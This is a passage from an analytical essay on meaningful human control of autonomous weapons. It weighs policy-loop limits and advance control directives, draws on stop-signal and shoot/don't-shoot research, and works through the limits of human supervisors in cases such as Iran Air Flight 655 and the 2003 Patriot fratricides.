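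Wood's thermostat example works because he knew in the morning that his colleague was coming. If she turned up unannounced at noon, he could do nothing for her until the next day. An ambulance that parks beside the target radar after launch poses the same problem. Wood could rightly reply that he controls the thermostat even though nobody ever controls every outcome. But many people want human control over weapons precisely so that someone can respond to the ambulance.

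The two accounts are closer than this exchange suggests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can control an effect from far away and long before it happens. They also accept that future autonomous weapons might be under meaningful control if their use is "properly constrained to the right kind of operations". For self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists, they suggest separate lanes, which is much like keeping an anti-tank weapon away from farmland.

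They are less confident than Wood about the people who would set the constraints. They criticise Roorda, who argued that commanders could keep enough control by following procedures such as NATO's for choosing targets. A rule requiring a general to weigh the relevant factors before launch doesn't make him able to do so. According to Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, those factors include the weapon's accuracy, its ability to follow the law in that particular place, the chance that an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether anyone could switch it off at once.

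### The policy loop and the firing loop

Wood makes his case partly in terms taken from Sean Welsh, who wrote *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* for The Conversation in 2016. Welsh separates the "policy loop", in which somebody makes the rules for what a weapon may attack, from the "firing loop", in which the weapon or its operator applies them. People are in both loops for a Patriot air-defence missile, because they write the targeting rules and also press a button to confirm each launch. For a sea mine, people are only in the policy loop, because they decide what will set it off and where to lay it, but the mine then fires without them.

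Wood concludes that the policy loop is what matters for control. Welsh wants people in both loops wherever the pace of battle allows, though he accepts some long-established exceptions, such as anti-tank and naval mines. He would ban any weapon that makes its own targeting rules. Wood's argument similarly excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, since nobody can set the rules in advance for a weapon that may rewrite them after launch.

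Some advocates of "meaningful" control take it to mean a hand on the trigger, while others would spread it across all the people who develop and deploy a weapon, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). The proposals at the United Nations talks seem to fall between these views. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) quotes an April 2026 summary by the chair of the expert group on autonomous weapons. The chair wants states to confine each weapon to a defined perimeter and to make sure that it cannot significantly change its own mission, both of which fit Wood's approach. But the chair also wants weapons that "can be deactivated in a timely manner". A timer might satisfy this, but if it means that somebody must be able to switch the weapon off when something goes wrong, no off-the-loop weapon qualifies.

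### Devitt's advance control directives

Wood says more about the limits than about how people would learn enough to set them well. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes a procedure for this, modelled on advance care directives in medicine. These emerged in the 1970s so that patients could refuse treatments such as tube feeding before they became too ill to decide. An "advance control directive" would similarly govern an autonomous system when nobody can reach it or keep up with it.

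A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, and experts in operations, simulation and decision-making. They would rehearse the mission in simulation at a speed people can follow. If the system defends a computer network faster than anyone can think, they would slow the simulation down and work through each decision. If it is an underwater drone that does almost nothing for long stretches, they would speed the simulation up to stay focused. They could also test the system with faulty sensors or delayed messages. After each run, they would adjust what the system may do and what should trigger it.

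The commander then signs the directive, and more senior commanders must understand its main decision points and accept ultimate responsibility. Devitt suggests the directive should cover the weapon's capabilities and weaknesses, the conditions it can work in, the missions it may carry out, the legal rules, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, safety procedures, the recovery of damaged equipment, and the records the system must keep. After the mission, the team uses those records to improve the next directive.

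Devitt also borrows the idea of informed consent from medicine. A patient's directive may be invalid if her doctors misled her, and similarly, a commander who has been told only some of the facts hasn't properly authorised an attack. Planners also need to consider what the system will fail to do. For example, should an autonomous vessel on a secret mission reveal its position to help a stranded boat full of civilians? Devitt doesn't defend any particular use of autonomous weapons, but thinks any justified use should have a directive.

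The medical comparison also gives reason for doubt. Devitt concedes that a wealth of evidence shows advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition can change quickly near the end of life, and it is very hard to discuss every possibility beforehand. Devitt hopes that directives will work better for machines, because designers can limit what a machine does and it cannot change its mind about the agreement. That makes the machine more predictable, but circumstances can still change, as they do for patients. When something unexpected happens, a patient's relatives and doctors can interpret her wishes, but a weapon out of contact has nobody to do this. The patient was also deciding about her own life, whereas the farmer on his tractor has not agreed to anything.

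*Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a later paper with almost the same title, also proposes replacing "control" with "command". It defines meaningful human control as direct oversight of a system by an operator who can intervene, and describes this as in tension with the benefits of autonomy. Commanders routinely give orders and leave others to carry them out, but those others are people, who can see when an order no longer makes sense.

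### How a directive compares with a drill

A directive is like a battle drill in that people work out a response before anyone needs it, tie it to a cue and rehearse it. A soldier caught in a near ambush doesn't weigh up whether to charge, because the people who wrote the manual did that for him, perhaps years earlier. If this is an acceptable way to prepare soldiers to kill, settling a response in advance cannot be wrong in itself. A directive might even involve more relevant thought than a drill, since the people writing it know the particular place and date.

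The person carrying out the drill, however, sees and hears much more than the drill requires. Suppose the crew of an enemy tank has climbed out and is waving a white shirt, but the engine is still running. A soldier with an anti-tank rocket may see the shirt and lower his launcher. Wood's anti-tank weapon would attack, because it responds to the vehicle's profile, noise and vibration and has no sensor that could detect a shirt.

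Designers could add a camera and train the software to recognise surrender, but the next case might be medics pulling a wounded driver out of the hatch. Planners can prepare the weapon only for cases they think of, while the soldier can sometimes respond to one that nobody foresaw. Requiring the weapon to be very confident before it attacks, as Wood suggests, doesn't remove this difficulty. Devitt points out that a sensor's 95 per cent confidence that it has found a truck shows only how well the image fits the model behind it. An enemy could produce the same reading with cardboard cut-outs of wheels.

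Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, describes a real weapon of this kind, Captor, an American sea mine from the late 1970s that released a torpedo when it detected a target. The Navy claimed that the mine could distinguish the sound of a Soviet attack submarine from other traffic. Schieman compares it with soldiers who have lost radio contact, whose commander expects them to work out what to do from the situation and from what they know of his aims. Captor could only recognise a certain noise and attack whatever was making it. It would presumably have done the same after a ceasefire unless somebody had disarmed it.

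A detailed plan can be dangerous even when people carry it out. Devitt mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. She concludes that both commanders and autonomous systems need to be agile. That agility is difficult to combine with a directive the system cannot deviate from.

A drilled soldier might still not notice the white shirt in time, and Heller's exhausted recruit might well shoot anyway. Soldiers also depart from good plans for bad reasons, such as revenge. The soldier has the advantage where surprises are common and he has a realistic chance of responding to them. During a twenty-minute search of empty desert, surprises may be so rare that a weapon that never departs from the plan is safer.

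### Mines, shells and fire-and-forget missiles

Wood replies that control doesn't have to last until impact. If it did, it would be inherently problematic to lay anti-tank mines, fire long-range artillery or launch "fire-and-forget" missiles, which guide themselves to the target, and he thinks it clearly isn't.

The missile is the least helpful of these comparisons, because somebody normally chooses its target before firing it. Artillery is a closer comparison, because the gunner may never see whom he hits but knows where the shell will land and roughly when. The user of an autonomous weapon knows nearly as much if it searches a single grid square for a few minutes.

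An anti-tank mine most resembles an off-the-loop weapon, but it matters that Wood mentions anti-tank mines rather than anti-personnel mines, which many states have banned by treaty. Anti-personnel mines kept killing civilians long after the soldiers who laid them had left. People who accept anti-tank mines may therefore still object to a weapon that stays dangerous for a long time without supervision, especially if it can attack people.

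Wood's comparisons therefore support a weapon that briefly searches a small area much better than one that roams a whole province for a week. Wood himself thinks responsible use requires narrow limits on time and place, so the remaining disagreement is largely about how narrow they should be.

### Who answers for a bad plan

The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that nobody could fairly be blamed if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. Schieman disagrees, because soldiers and their commanders have always shared responsibility for killing in war. He gives the example of Steven Green, an American private in Iraq who, with several comrades, raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl. Green also shot her parents and her six-year-old sister. He had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman thinks that Green was plainly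 guilty, but that his superiors were also to blame because they should have known he was unfit to carry a weapon.

The law recognises this kind of blame. After the Second World War, the Allies executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for failing to prevent atrocities by his troops, and the standard named after him covers what commanders should have known as well as what they knew. In Schieman's view, an officer who sends an anti-tank weapon over busy farmland is responsible in the same way. Commanders already restrict their soldiers' fire by time, place and type of target, and they would have to do the same for the weapon. Schieman admits that this will demand even more foresight and competence from them.

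This is a good answer to Sparrow, but blaming the officer afterwards doesn't save the farmer. Soldiers who share responsibility with the officer can also object to a bad plan or report a crime, and she loses that benefit when she uses a machine. Justin Watt, a private in Green's unit, pieced together what had happened and reported it, even though he was serving in remote places alongside the murderers, who were armed.

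Soldiers don't reliably provide this check, and planners with plenty of time can still make terrible choices. Schieman also discusses the American firebombing of sixty-seven Japanese cities under General Curtis LeMay. LeMay and his staff planned the campaign, and the bomber crews carried it out. Robert McNamara, who helped plan it, later said that he and LeMay "were behaving as war criminals".

Wood sets such cases aside by assuming that everyone acts in good faith, meaning that states, companies and armies at least try to obey the law. Otherwise, he says, no rule about control would matter. The assumption is reasonable for explaining what control is, but a lot can go wrong even when everyone acts in good faith. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets the tracing condition, because the programmers know the weapon's weaknesses but expect commanders to allow for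 them, while the commanders accept responsibility but think the weapon is better than it is.

Good faith is also harder to maintain under pressure. Each hour or field put off limits may let some enemy tanks escape, so a commander who is losing has a strong motive to believe that the farmers are asleep. To guard against this, an army could have someone outside the battle set the widest permissible limits, then build those limits into the weapon so that the commander could narrow them but not widen them.

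## Can a drilled action be interrupted?

A soldier has an advantage over a weapon with preset limits only if he can lower his launcher when an enemy crew waves a white shirt. Philosophers disagree about what happens in a skilled person's mind when he interrupts an action in this way. Psychologists have measured how late people can stop a movement and how often they shoot the wrong person in simulations. Their experiments show that people can often interrupt fast, practised actions, but a delay of a fraction of a second can make stopping unlikely.

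### Three accounts of skill

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, held that experts act well without thinking. A learner driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. With experience she stops needing the rules and responds directly to the road. Dreyfus called this direct response "coping". He thought that reflecting during the act usually makes it worse. One of his examples was Chuck Knoblauch, a New York Yankees baseball player who began to miss easy throws when he had time to think but could still make difficult ones in a hurry. Dreyfus accepted that experts may deliberate when something goes wrong or when they want to improve.

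John McDowell, a philosopher at Pittsburgh, agreed that experts need not stop to reflect, but argued that they still act for reasons. On his view, a chess master playing at great speed can still say why he moved his bishop if somebody asks. He moved it for that reason, even though he didn't think the reason through beforehand.

Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain (2016), in *Cognition in Skilled Action*, propose that skilled people think while acting automatically. In what they call "meshed" control, automatic processes control most of the movement, while conscious attention goes to the larger aims and anything unusual about the situation. For example, an experienced driver works the clutch without thinking about it, which leaves her free to judge whether the lorry ahead will pull out.

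Suppose an experienced soldier in a firefight is raising his rifle at a man in a doorway when he sees that the man is holding a telephone. Dreyfus would expect the soldier to lower the rifle without deliberating, because telling a telephone from a gun is part of his skill, and to deliberate only if the scene stopped making sense to him. McDowell would expect the same movement, but would add that the soldier holds fire for a reason he could give. If control is meshed, drill should help the soldier think, because he can attend to the man instead of his feet or his safety catch.

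All these accounts allow that a drilled soldier can stop, but they disagree about how much thought stopping involves. Dreyfus's account is the least reassuring about new soldiers, because it describes experts. A private who has spent a few months firing at silhouettes may have learned to shoot fast without learning to see the differences that an expert sees.

McDowell's view is hard to test, since a soldier who acted without any reason might make one up afterwards. Meshed control is easier to test because it implies that people with less attention to spare will make worse decisions about whom to shoot. *Examining cognition in action* (Zanesco, Denkova and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of students and police officers in which people with less working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind while using it) were more likely to fire at unarmed targets. This fits meshed control, though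 Dreyfus could reply that the students were not experts.

A talk at the University of Oslo (2020) suggested that the meshed account makes habit look too passive. It argued that habits can themselves call up conscious control, and that a person's feelings and surroundings affect how well the two work together. A soldier trained to look at people's hands might notice the telephone out of habit, and only then think about what he is doing. Fear, or a comrade pushing in behind him, might prevent him from thinking about it.

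### The race between acting and stopping

Psychologists study interruption with the stop-signal task. In a common version, a person presses a left or right key as soon as an arrow appears. On about a quarter of the trials, a cross replaces the arrow after a short delay, and the person must try not to press. In 1984 Gordon Logan and William Cowan explained the results as a race between a "go" process started by the arrow and a "stop" process started by the cross. If the go process finishes first, the person presses the key despite the cross.

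When someone successfully stops an action, there is no response to time, so researchers have to infer how long stopping takes. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) recommends adjusting the delay between the signal to act and the signal to stop, lengthening it after each successful stop and shortening it after each failure, until the person fails about half the time. At that delay, the stop process finishes at about the person's median response time. Subtracting the delay from the median therefore gives a simple estimate of the stopping time, although the guide recommends a more robust calculation.

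The model also predicts how often people will fail. As *Inseparability of Go and Stop in Inhibitory Control* explains, the failure rate is the share of responses that finish before the delay plus the stopping time. If response times follow a normal distribution, this gives

P(failure) = Φ((*d* + *s* − *m*) / *σ*)

where *d* is the delay before the stop signal, *s* the stopping time, *m* the mean response time and *σ* its standard deviation. Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value.

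Suppose, using invented numbers, that a soldier takes 500 milliseconds on average to fire after a figure appears, with a standard deviation of 100, and needs 220 milliseconds to stop. If he sees the telephone after 200 milliseconds, his stop process finishes at 420. That is 0.8 standard deviations below his mean response time, so he fires anyway about 21 per cent of the time. If he sees it after 350 milliseconds, the stop process finishes at 570, and he fires about 76 per cent of the time.

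Drill is supposed to make responses faster, and speed alone makes them harder to stop. The table shows how often the same soldier would fail to stop if only his mean response time changed.

| Mean time to fire | Sees the telephone at 200 ms | Sees the telephone at 350 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 400 ms | 58% | 96% |
| 500 ms | 21% | 76% |
| 600 ms | 4% | 38% |

If an army trains soldiers to fire 100 milliseconds sooner without also helping them stop faster or see the telephone earlier, it should therefore expect more of these mistakes. A soldier who waits an extra 100 milliseconds makes far fewer of them, but gives a man who does have a gun more time to shoot.

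Laboratory participants are told to respond as fast as they can and not to wait for the stop signal, because waiting spoils the measurement. Soldiers who expect to meet civilians can wait, so they may hold fire more often than the laboratory results suggest.

But laboratory stop signals are also easier to notice than a telephone in a dark room. Verbruggen and colleagues recommend obvious signals, partly because people sometimes fail to start the stop process, even when the signal appears together with the arrow. If the soldier failed to register the telephone one time in ten, his failure rate at 200 milliseconds would rise from 21 to about 29 per cent. To prevent those added failures, he would have to notice the telephone more reliably, because stopping faster would not help.

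The basic model also assumes the two processes are independent, which is only approximately true. *Inseparability of Go and Stop in Inhibitory Control* argues that people's ability to stop depends partly on how easily they can tell the go signals apart. The model may therefore be less accurate for a soldier struggling to make out what he is looking at.

### The point of no return

The arrow signals when laboratory participants should act, but people also start movements without a signal. In the 1980s the physiologist Benjamin Libet studied the readiness potential, a slow change in brain activity that can begin more than a second before such a movement. He found that it started several hundred milliseconds before people reported deciding to move. If the movement had to follow once this activity began, people would become aware of their decision too late to change it.

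Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015), in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, tested this with a game against a computer. Ten participants chose when to press a floor button with one foot. They won a point if they pressed it while a light was green and lost a point if they pressed it after the light had turned red. At first the light turned red at random times. The researchers then trained the computer to recognise the brain activity that came before each participant's movements, and had it turn the light red whenever it predicted a press. They also recorded activity in the calf muscle to find out when each movement began.

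*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a later review that describes the experiment, reports that participants beat the computer in roughly two thirds of trials when the red lights were random, but in only a third once the computer was predicting their movements. In about 20 per cent of the later trials, they pressed the button despite the red light. In about 15 per cent, they started to move but stopped before they reached the button. If the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement began, participants could usually avoid moving at all. If it turned red later than that, they could not help starting to move, although they could sometimes still avoid pressing the button.

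The point of no return for starting a movement therefore comes earlier than the one for completing it. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* supports this with a stop-signal experiment that measured how hard people pressed on a sensor. They could halt a movement they had partly begun if the force had not crossed a threshold. A soldier whose finger has started to tighten might similarly be able to relax it before the trigger releases. The Army's permission to interrupt a shot up to that moment would then be more realistic, though neither experiment used a trigger.

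The 200-millisecond figure is approximate. According to the same review, it is likely to vary from trial to trial, and *Probing for Intentions* mentions an earlier estimate of about 130 milliseconds. The review also warns against letting predictions from brain activity trigger critical actions, because the person would act sooner but lose the chance to reconsider. A rifle that fired as soon as it detected the soldier's intention would take away that chance.

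The duel tested ten people pressing a button for points, so it can't tell us much about killing. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* points out that such arbitrary movements have no consequences, and that some recent experiments did not find the readiness potential before more deliberate choices. Reimer's *What does it mean to inhibit an Action?* questions using Libet's idea of a "veto" to interpret the duel. For Libet, a veto meant the conscious mind overruling an impulse, such as the urge to hit someone. The participants in the duel had agreed beforehand to stop at a red light, so they may just have been following a rule.

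### Training people not to shoot

A study of simulated shooting gives more direct evidence about wrongful shots. In *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment*, Biggs, Cain and Mitroff (2015) had 88 young adults clear rooms in a Nintendo Wii game with a pistol-shaped controller. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Firearm Shooting Errors Could Be Reduced Through Cognitive Training*, each room held three to nine armed enemies and one to five unarmed civilians. Players lost points for shooting civilians and failed the scenario if they hit five.

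Players who did worse on the stop-signal task shot more civilians, as did players with more attention problems. Fidgeting and other signs of physical restlessness made no difference, so the researchers concluded that the mistakes came from trouble with attention and with stopping a response.

They then randomly assigned 57 of the participants to one of two kinds of computer training, in three one-hour sessions on consecutive days. One group practised withholding responses, while the other practised searching for things on a screen, to check whether any training would help. Afterwards the first group shot fewer civilians than before, and the second group's performance did not change. Biggs told Duke Today's *Brain Training May Help Avoid Civilian Casualties* (2015) that players in the first group also shot more of the right targets, which suggests that the training did not just make them reluctant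 to fire.

This is good evidence that some people can learn to withhold a wrongful shot without becoming slower to defend themselves. However, the participants were civilians playing a game with nothing to fear, and the researchers had yet to find out how long the improvement lasts. In *Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?*, Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues (2019) addressed part of these problems by testing trained police officers with their own weapons and live ammunition, and also found an improvement after cognitive training.

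Harris, Wilson and colleagues (2023) reported a stricter trial with less encouraging results in *Can cognitive training capitalise on near transfer effects?* They stated their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance and recruited 73 students, of whom 49 completed the main phase. One group searched pictures for a weapon while ignoring a distracting item, and the other searched without the distraction. The distraction group got better at a similar test of ignoring irrelevant arrows, but no better at a computerised shoot/don't-shoot task. This suggests that a benefit may not carry over even to a slightly different exercise, let alone to a real firefight, which differs far more. The result doesn't directly contradict Biggs and colleagues, whose trainees practised stopping responses rather than ignoring distractions.

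More realistic practice might carry over better. In *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, 7 of 24 people fired at an unarmed person before training against live opponents with non-lethal ammunition, and none did so afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from having faced a similar test before.

### Fear, fatigue and experience

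Many of the experiments on wrongful shots under stress involve police officers, who have to decide as fast as soldiers but usually face fewer opponents and stricter rules. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* (Li and Cui, 2026) reviews 15 studies that tracked where people looked. In a Dutch experiment with 36 officers, Nieuwenhuys and colleagues used a cannon that fired plastic pellets at the officers' legs to make them anxious. The rate of wrongful shots rose from about 12 to 18 per cent.

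The officers took about 380 milliseconds to fire wrongful shots and 461 to fire correct ones. Anxiety did not measurably change where they looked. Li and Cui conclude that anxious officers expected a threat and began to shoot before they had checked. Under the race model, wrongful shots may also be fast because slower ones are more likely to lose the race and never happen. In either case, the officer commits to shooting before the evidence has affected his decision. In a follow-up experiment, officers were still more likely to shoot wrongly under threat after three weeks of realistic training.

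Experienced officers seem to do better partly because they look at the suspect's hand. In another study in the review, 11 elite officers and 13 novices faced a suspect who drew either a gun or a phone. When the suspect drew a phone, novices fired about 62 per cent of the time and elite officers 18 per cent. The elite officers increasingly looked at the object in the suspect's hand as the encounter went on, while novices often looked down at their own weapon. In the race model, looking at the hand early makes the stop signal arrive sooner. For the invented soldier who takes 500 milliseconds to fire, seeing the telephone at 200 milliseconds instead of 350 would cut the failure rate from 76 to 21 per cent, even though he would still take as long to stop once he had seen it.

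Soldiers show a similar pattern. *A virtual reality test to evaluate dismounted soldiers' cognitive and psychomotor performance* (Koedijk, Landman and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 Dutch special forces marines with 17 soldiers who support such units. Each cleared eight virtual rooms alone, and did so again after a night without sleep. Some rooms had a crying child or a barking dog in the background. The special forces shot fewer unarmed people. They were also older, more experienced and more carefully selected, so training may not explain the whole difference.

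Losing a night's sleep made no significant difference to either group, which seems to count against Heller's picture of the exhausted recruit. But the soldiers had already been through similar rooms once, and that practice may have hidden an effect of tiredness. They could also make at most four wrongful shots in each test, so a small effect would have been hard to detect.

Zanesco and colleagues tested many more soldiers, 356 in 45 U.S. Army squads. In one task, the soldiers pressed a key for every digit except 3. In another, they had one second to shoot at life-size images of people pointing weapons, and had to hold fire when the people were unarmed. Soldiers who were more accurate in the digit task did better in the shooting drill at both bases where they were tested. This links holding fire to sustained attention, but doesn't show that training attention would prevent mistakes.

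The evidence on stress is mixed. *Target size, self-efficacy, and stress as determinants of precision* cites a meta-analysis in which pressure reduced shooting accuracy by 14.8 per cent but raised decision errors only slightly. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, military personnel threatened with an electric shock fired sooner and with less confidence, but were no worse at telling friends from enemies. Unclear targets were a bigger problem because they made people more willing to shoot at both friends and enemies.

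Studies have linked lethal-force errors to both higher and lower bodily arousal. *Heart rate variability in police research* describes a study in which each one-point rise on an index of stress activation increased the odds of such an error by 25 per cent. But *Physiological stress differentially impacts cognitive performance* reports that, among police officers dealing with simulated mental health crises, these errors were associated with lower arousal. One possible reason is that some calm officers haven't noticed the danger.

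### More than one chance to stop

Nearly all these experiments measure a single response that lasts about half a second, but soldiers do much of their killing in longer actions. A soldier who fires several aimed shots can stop between them. During an assault on a trench he may spend minutes moving, taking cover and reloading, and on a patrol he may watch a group of men for an hour before anything happens. Even if he could never interrupt a trigger pull, he could still break off the assault or decide not to start it.

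Small chances of noticing a mistake can add up over an assault. Suppose a soldier has a 10 per cent chance of noticing a mistake at each of ten moments. If the chances were independent, he would have about a 65 per cent chance of noticing it at least once. Real chances are less independent. A soldier who has decided that a farmhouse is an enemy position will tend to interpret what he sees next to fit that belief, and he may take a shot fired by the soldier beside him as confirmation.

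Some of the openings also leave a soldier little attention for reconsidering what he is doing. A soldier running through a near ambush may have several seconds between shots, but he needs them to find cover and keep track of his comrades. If control is meshed, well-drilled soldiers should have more attention left over in those seconds than badly drilled ones. Drill could then make it easier to call off an attack, even though it makes a single shot harder to stop.

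### Stopping on a cue and moral deliberation

The experiments measure whether people can stop when they meet a cue that they already know means "stop". Koedijk and colleagues told their soldiers to immediately shoot anyone holding a firearm, so the soldiers had to find out who was armed, but not decide whether an armed person ought to die. *The effect of transcutaneous auricular vagus nerve stimulation* uses a task even further from moral deliberation. It treats mistakenly pressing a key in response to the digit 3 as relevant to decisions about shooting during military operations. The task may be a fair measure of self-control, but it gives participants no moral reason to hold back.

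Moral deliberation is about what should count as a reason to stop. A soldier may see a boy of twelve with a rifle, or an enemy who has slung his weapon to carry a wounded friend. No simple visual cue, such as a telephone in the hand instead of a gun, settles whether he should shoot, and his orders may permit him to fire. He might deliberate well and still shoot because his finger was already moving. He might also spare an unarmed man without any moral thought, because a simulator of the kind Protevi describes had trained him to. Performance on a stop-signal task is therefore weak evidence of whether soldiers deliberate.

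Testing moral deliberation in combat would require a case where the trained cue and the moral reason conflict. For example, soldiers in a virtual assault could have permission to attack armed men at a farmhouse. Halfway through, some would see the men carrying wounded villagers to safety. Others would see them carrying crates, which is just as surprising but gives no comparable reason to spare the men. If both groups paused equally often, surprise would be enough to explain this. If soldiers broke off mainly when they saw the wounded, they would be responding to something morally important.

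The experimenters would have to use situations the soldiers had never trained for, since otherwise the wounded villagers could become another drilled cue. They could also ask the soldiers afterwards, with no time pressure, what they thought they should have done, and compare the answers with what they did, which would avoid assuming that there is one right answer. Giving some soldiers more time, or a second task to occupy their attention, would help show whether breaking off the drilled action required conscious thought or only a quick and sensitive response. McDowell might count both as responding to reasons.

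*Performing when it matters*, a thesis on stress and performance, comes closer to this than the shooting experiments do. In one of its studies, 670 military personnel and civilians worked through war-related moral trade-offs online. Such a study can show which lives people value and how they weigh them, but the participants were not carrying out an attack that they would have had to stop. Simulating an attack on a virtual farmhouse could add that element, though the soldiers would still know that nobody inside could die.

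## Can a supervisor stop an autonomous weapon in time?

People in the stop-signal experiments had to stop their own hands, whereas someone supervising an autonomous weapon has to use a screen and a radio link to stop a machine that may be many kilometres away. She often has more time than the soldier at the door, but stopping the weapon takes more steps. A human "on the loop" is a safeguard only if she can complete all of them in time.

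### Ten seconds in a dive

Suppose a loitering munition dives straight down at an enemy radar from 500 metres, at a steady 50 metres a second. It will hit in 10 seconds. Just as the dive begins, an ambulance pulls up beside the radar.

To save the people inside, the supervisor has to notice the dive, understand what her screen shows, judge that the attack should stop, and send the command, which then has to take effect. If the munition pulls out of its dive in a curve with a radius of 100 metres, it must begin turning at least 100 metres up, which is two seconds before impact. The times below are invented to illustrate how long each step might take.

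| Step | What has to happen | Watching one munition | Watching several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | She sees that the dive has begun | 1 s | 4 s |
| Understand | She recognises the ambulance | 2 s | 3 s |
| Judge | She decides that the attack should stop | 2 s | 2 s |
| Send | She gives the command to the right munition | 1 s | 2 s |
| Take effect | The munition pulls out of its dive | 2 s | 2 s |
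| **Total** | | **8 s** | **13 s** |

The supervisor can stop the munition with two seconds to spare when she is watching only one. When she is watching several, she is three seconds too late, and she would be too late even if she could judge the case instantly. She spends most of the extra time noticing the problem, so an alarm would help a supervisor in her position more than quicker moral judgement would.

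If she supervises twenty munitions and they all dive together, she has half a second for each, which is too short for any step in the table. She could give one her full attention, but then nobody would be watching the other nineteen. If one of the twenty attacks is a mistake and she picks one to watch at random, she has a 5 per cent chance of picking the mistaken one.

The munitions don't have to dive together, though. If each of the twenty dived at a random moment during a forty-minute search, any particular dive would have about a 15 per cent chance of overlapping with another, so one person might be able to supervise them all. But commanders often want weapons to arrive together, because a simultaneous attack is harder to defend against.

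The outcome also depends on what the munition does if she doesn't respond. If it attacks unless she objects, a delay may let the people in the ambulance die, but if it circles until she approves, a delay may only let the radar escape. Requiring her approval puts her back in the loop, which is a reasonable precaution when the target is a radar on a hillside rather than a missile heading for a ship.

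Armed forces have three reasons to want autonomy, according to van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*. The radio link may be poor or jammed, events may move too fast for a remote operator, or there may be too many machines to steer individually. The human on the loop tends to be least able to help in these same conditions, because jamming can block the abort command, fast events leave little time to decide, and large numbers of machines divide the supervisor's attention.

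### Iran Air Flight 655

Crews with much longer than ten seconds have also failed to catch a mistake. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, with some 290 people on board. The captain turned the firing key himself, so the attack was not autonomous. But his crew, like a supervisor, had to use the displays of a highly automated combat system, Aegis, to decide whether something was wrong.

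The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with the data Aegis recorded. The airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian military also used. It climbed steadily for seven minutes, inside its assigned air corridor, until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. Throughout the flight its transponder sent a type of code that civilian aircraft use, though military aircraft can send it too.

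One operator briefly saw a second code, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because his equipment was still receiving signals from the area around the airport after the airliner had left. He announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screen in front of the captain.

Shortly before the launch, another operator began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air defence had the altitude on the console in front of him but passed on the report without checking it. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told the inquiry. The large screens could not show altitude as it changed, so the captain did not see the contradiction.

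The captain had known about the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. For most of that time he was concentrating on a battle with Iranian gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply that books fell off the desks. He showed some restraint, since he had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited until the aircraft was about 10 miles away. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge him. The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, had judged the aircraft harmless.

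The crew had prepared for much of this. They had practised against simulated missiles, terrorist aircraft and small boats, and completed three exercises on the rules of engagement. In one exercise in the Philippines, they had to pick out attacking aircraft from ordinary air traffic. But the ship deployed early and missed two further exercises for the region. The captain had also reorganised the air-defence team, which left an officer who had not finished qualifying in a post that might otherwise have provided a second check.

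Two Navy medical specialists suggested that the crew had experienced "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the crew were convinced an F-14 was attacking, they unconsciously made new information fit that belief. Nobody fired by reflex, so drill in the narrow sense was not to blame, but the crew had trained to act on one another's reports. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended this habit, arguing correctly that nobody can double-check every piece of data during combat. However, the habit also allowed one man's error to reach the captain within seconds.

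Automation did little to cause the mistake. The investigating officer thought that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) go further in *What is Human in Judgment?*, claiming that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The inquiry doesn't support this, since Crowe pointed out that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft. It supplied a rising altitude and a civilian code, and the crew had to interpret them.

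It is unclear whether a correct altitude report would have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought that the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. (The pilot was probably too busy climbing to monitor the distress frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for.) Both men were judging officers on their own side, and Iran had not supplied the flight recorder or other evidence. If Crowe was right, correcting the altitude error would not have been enough, because the crew's whole interpretation was wrong.

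### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system contributed more to the mistakes made with it. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* also describes a third incident, in which a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

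According to MIT Technology Review, a Patriot crew sees the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen rather than the aircraft itself, and the system sends coded signals that prompt friendly aircraft to identify themselves. In the Tornado's case, the crew had about 60 seconds to decide whether the dot on the screen was a returning bomber or an Iraqi missile, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

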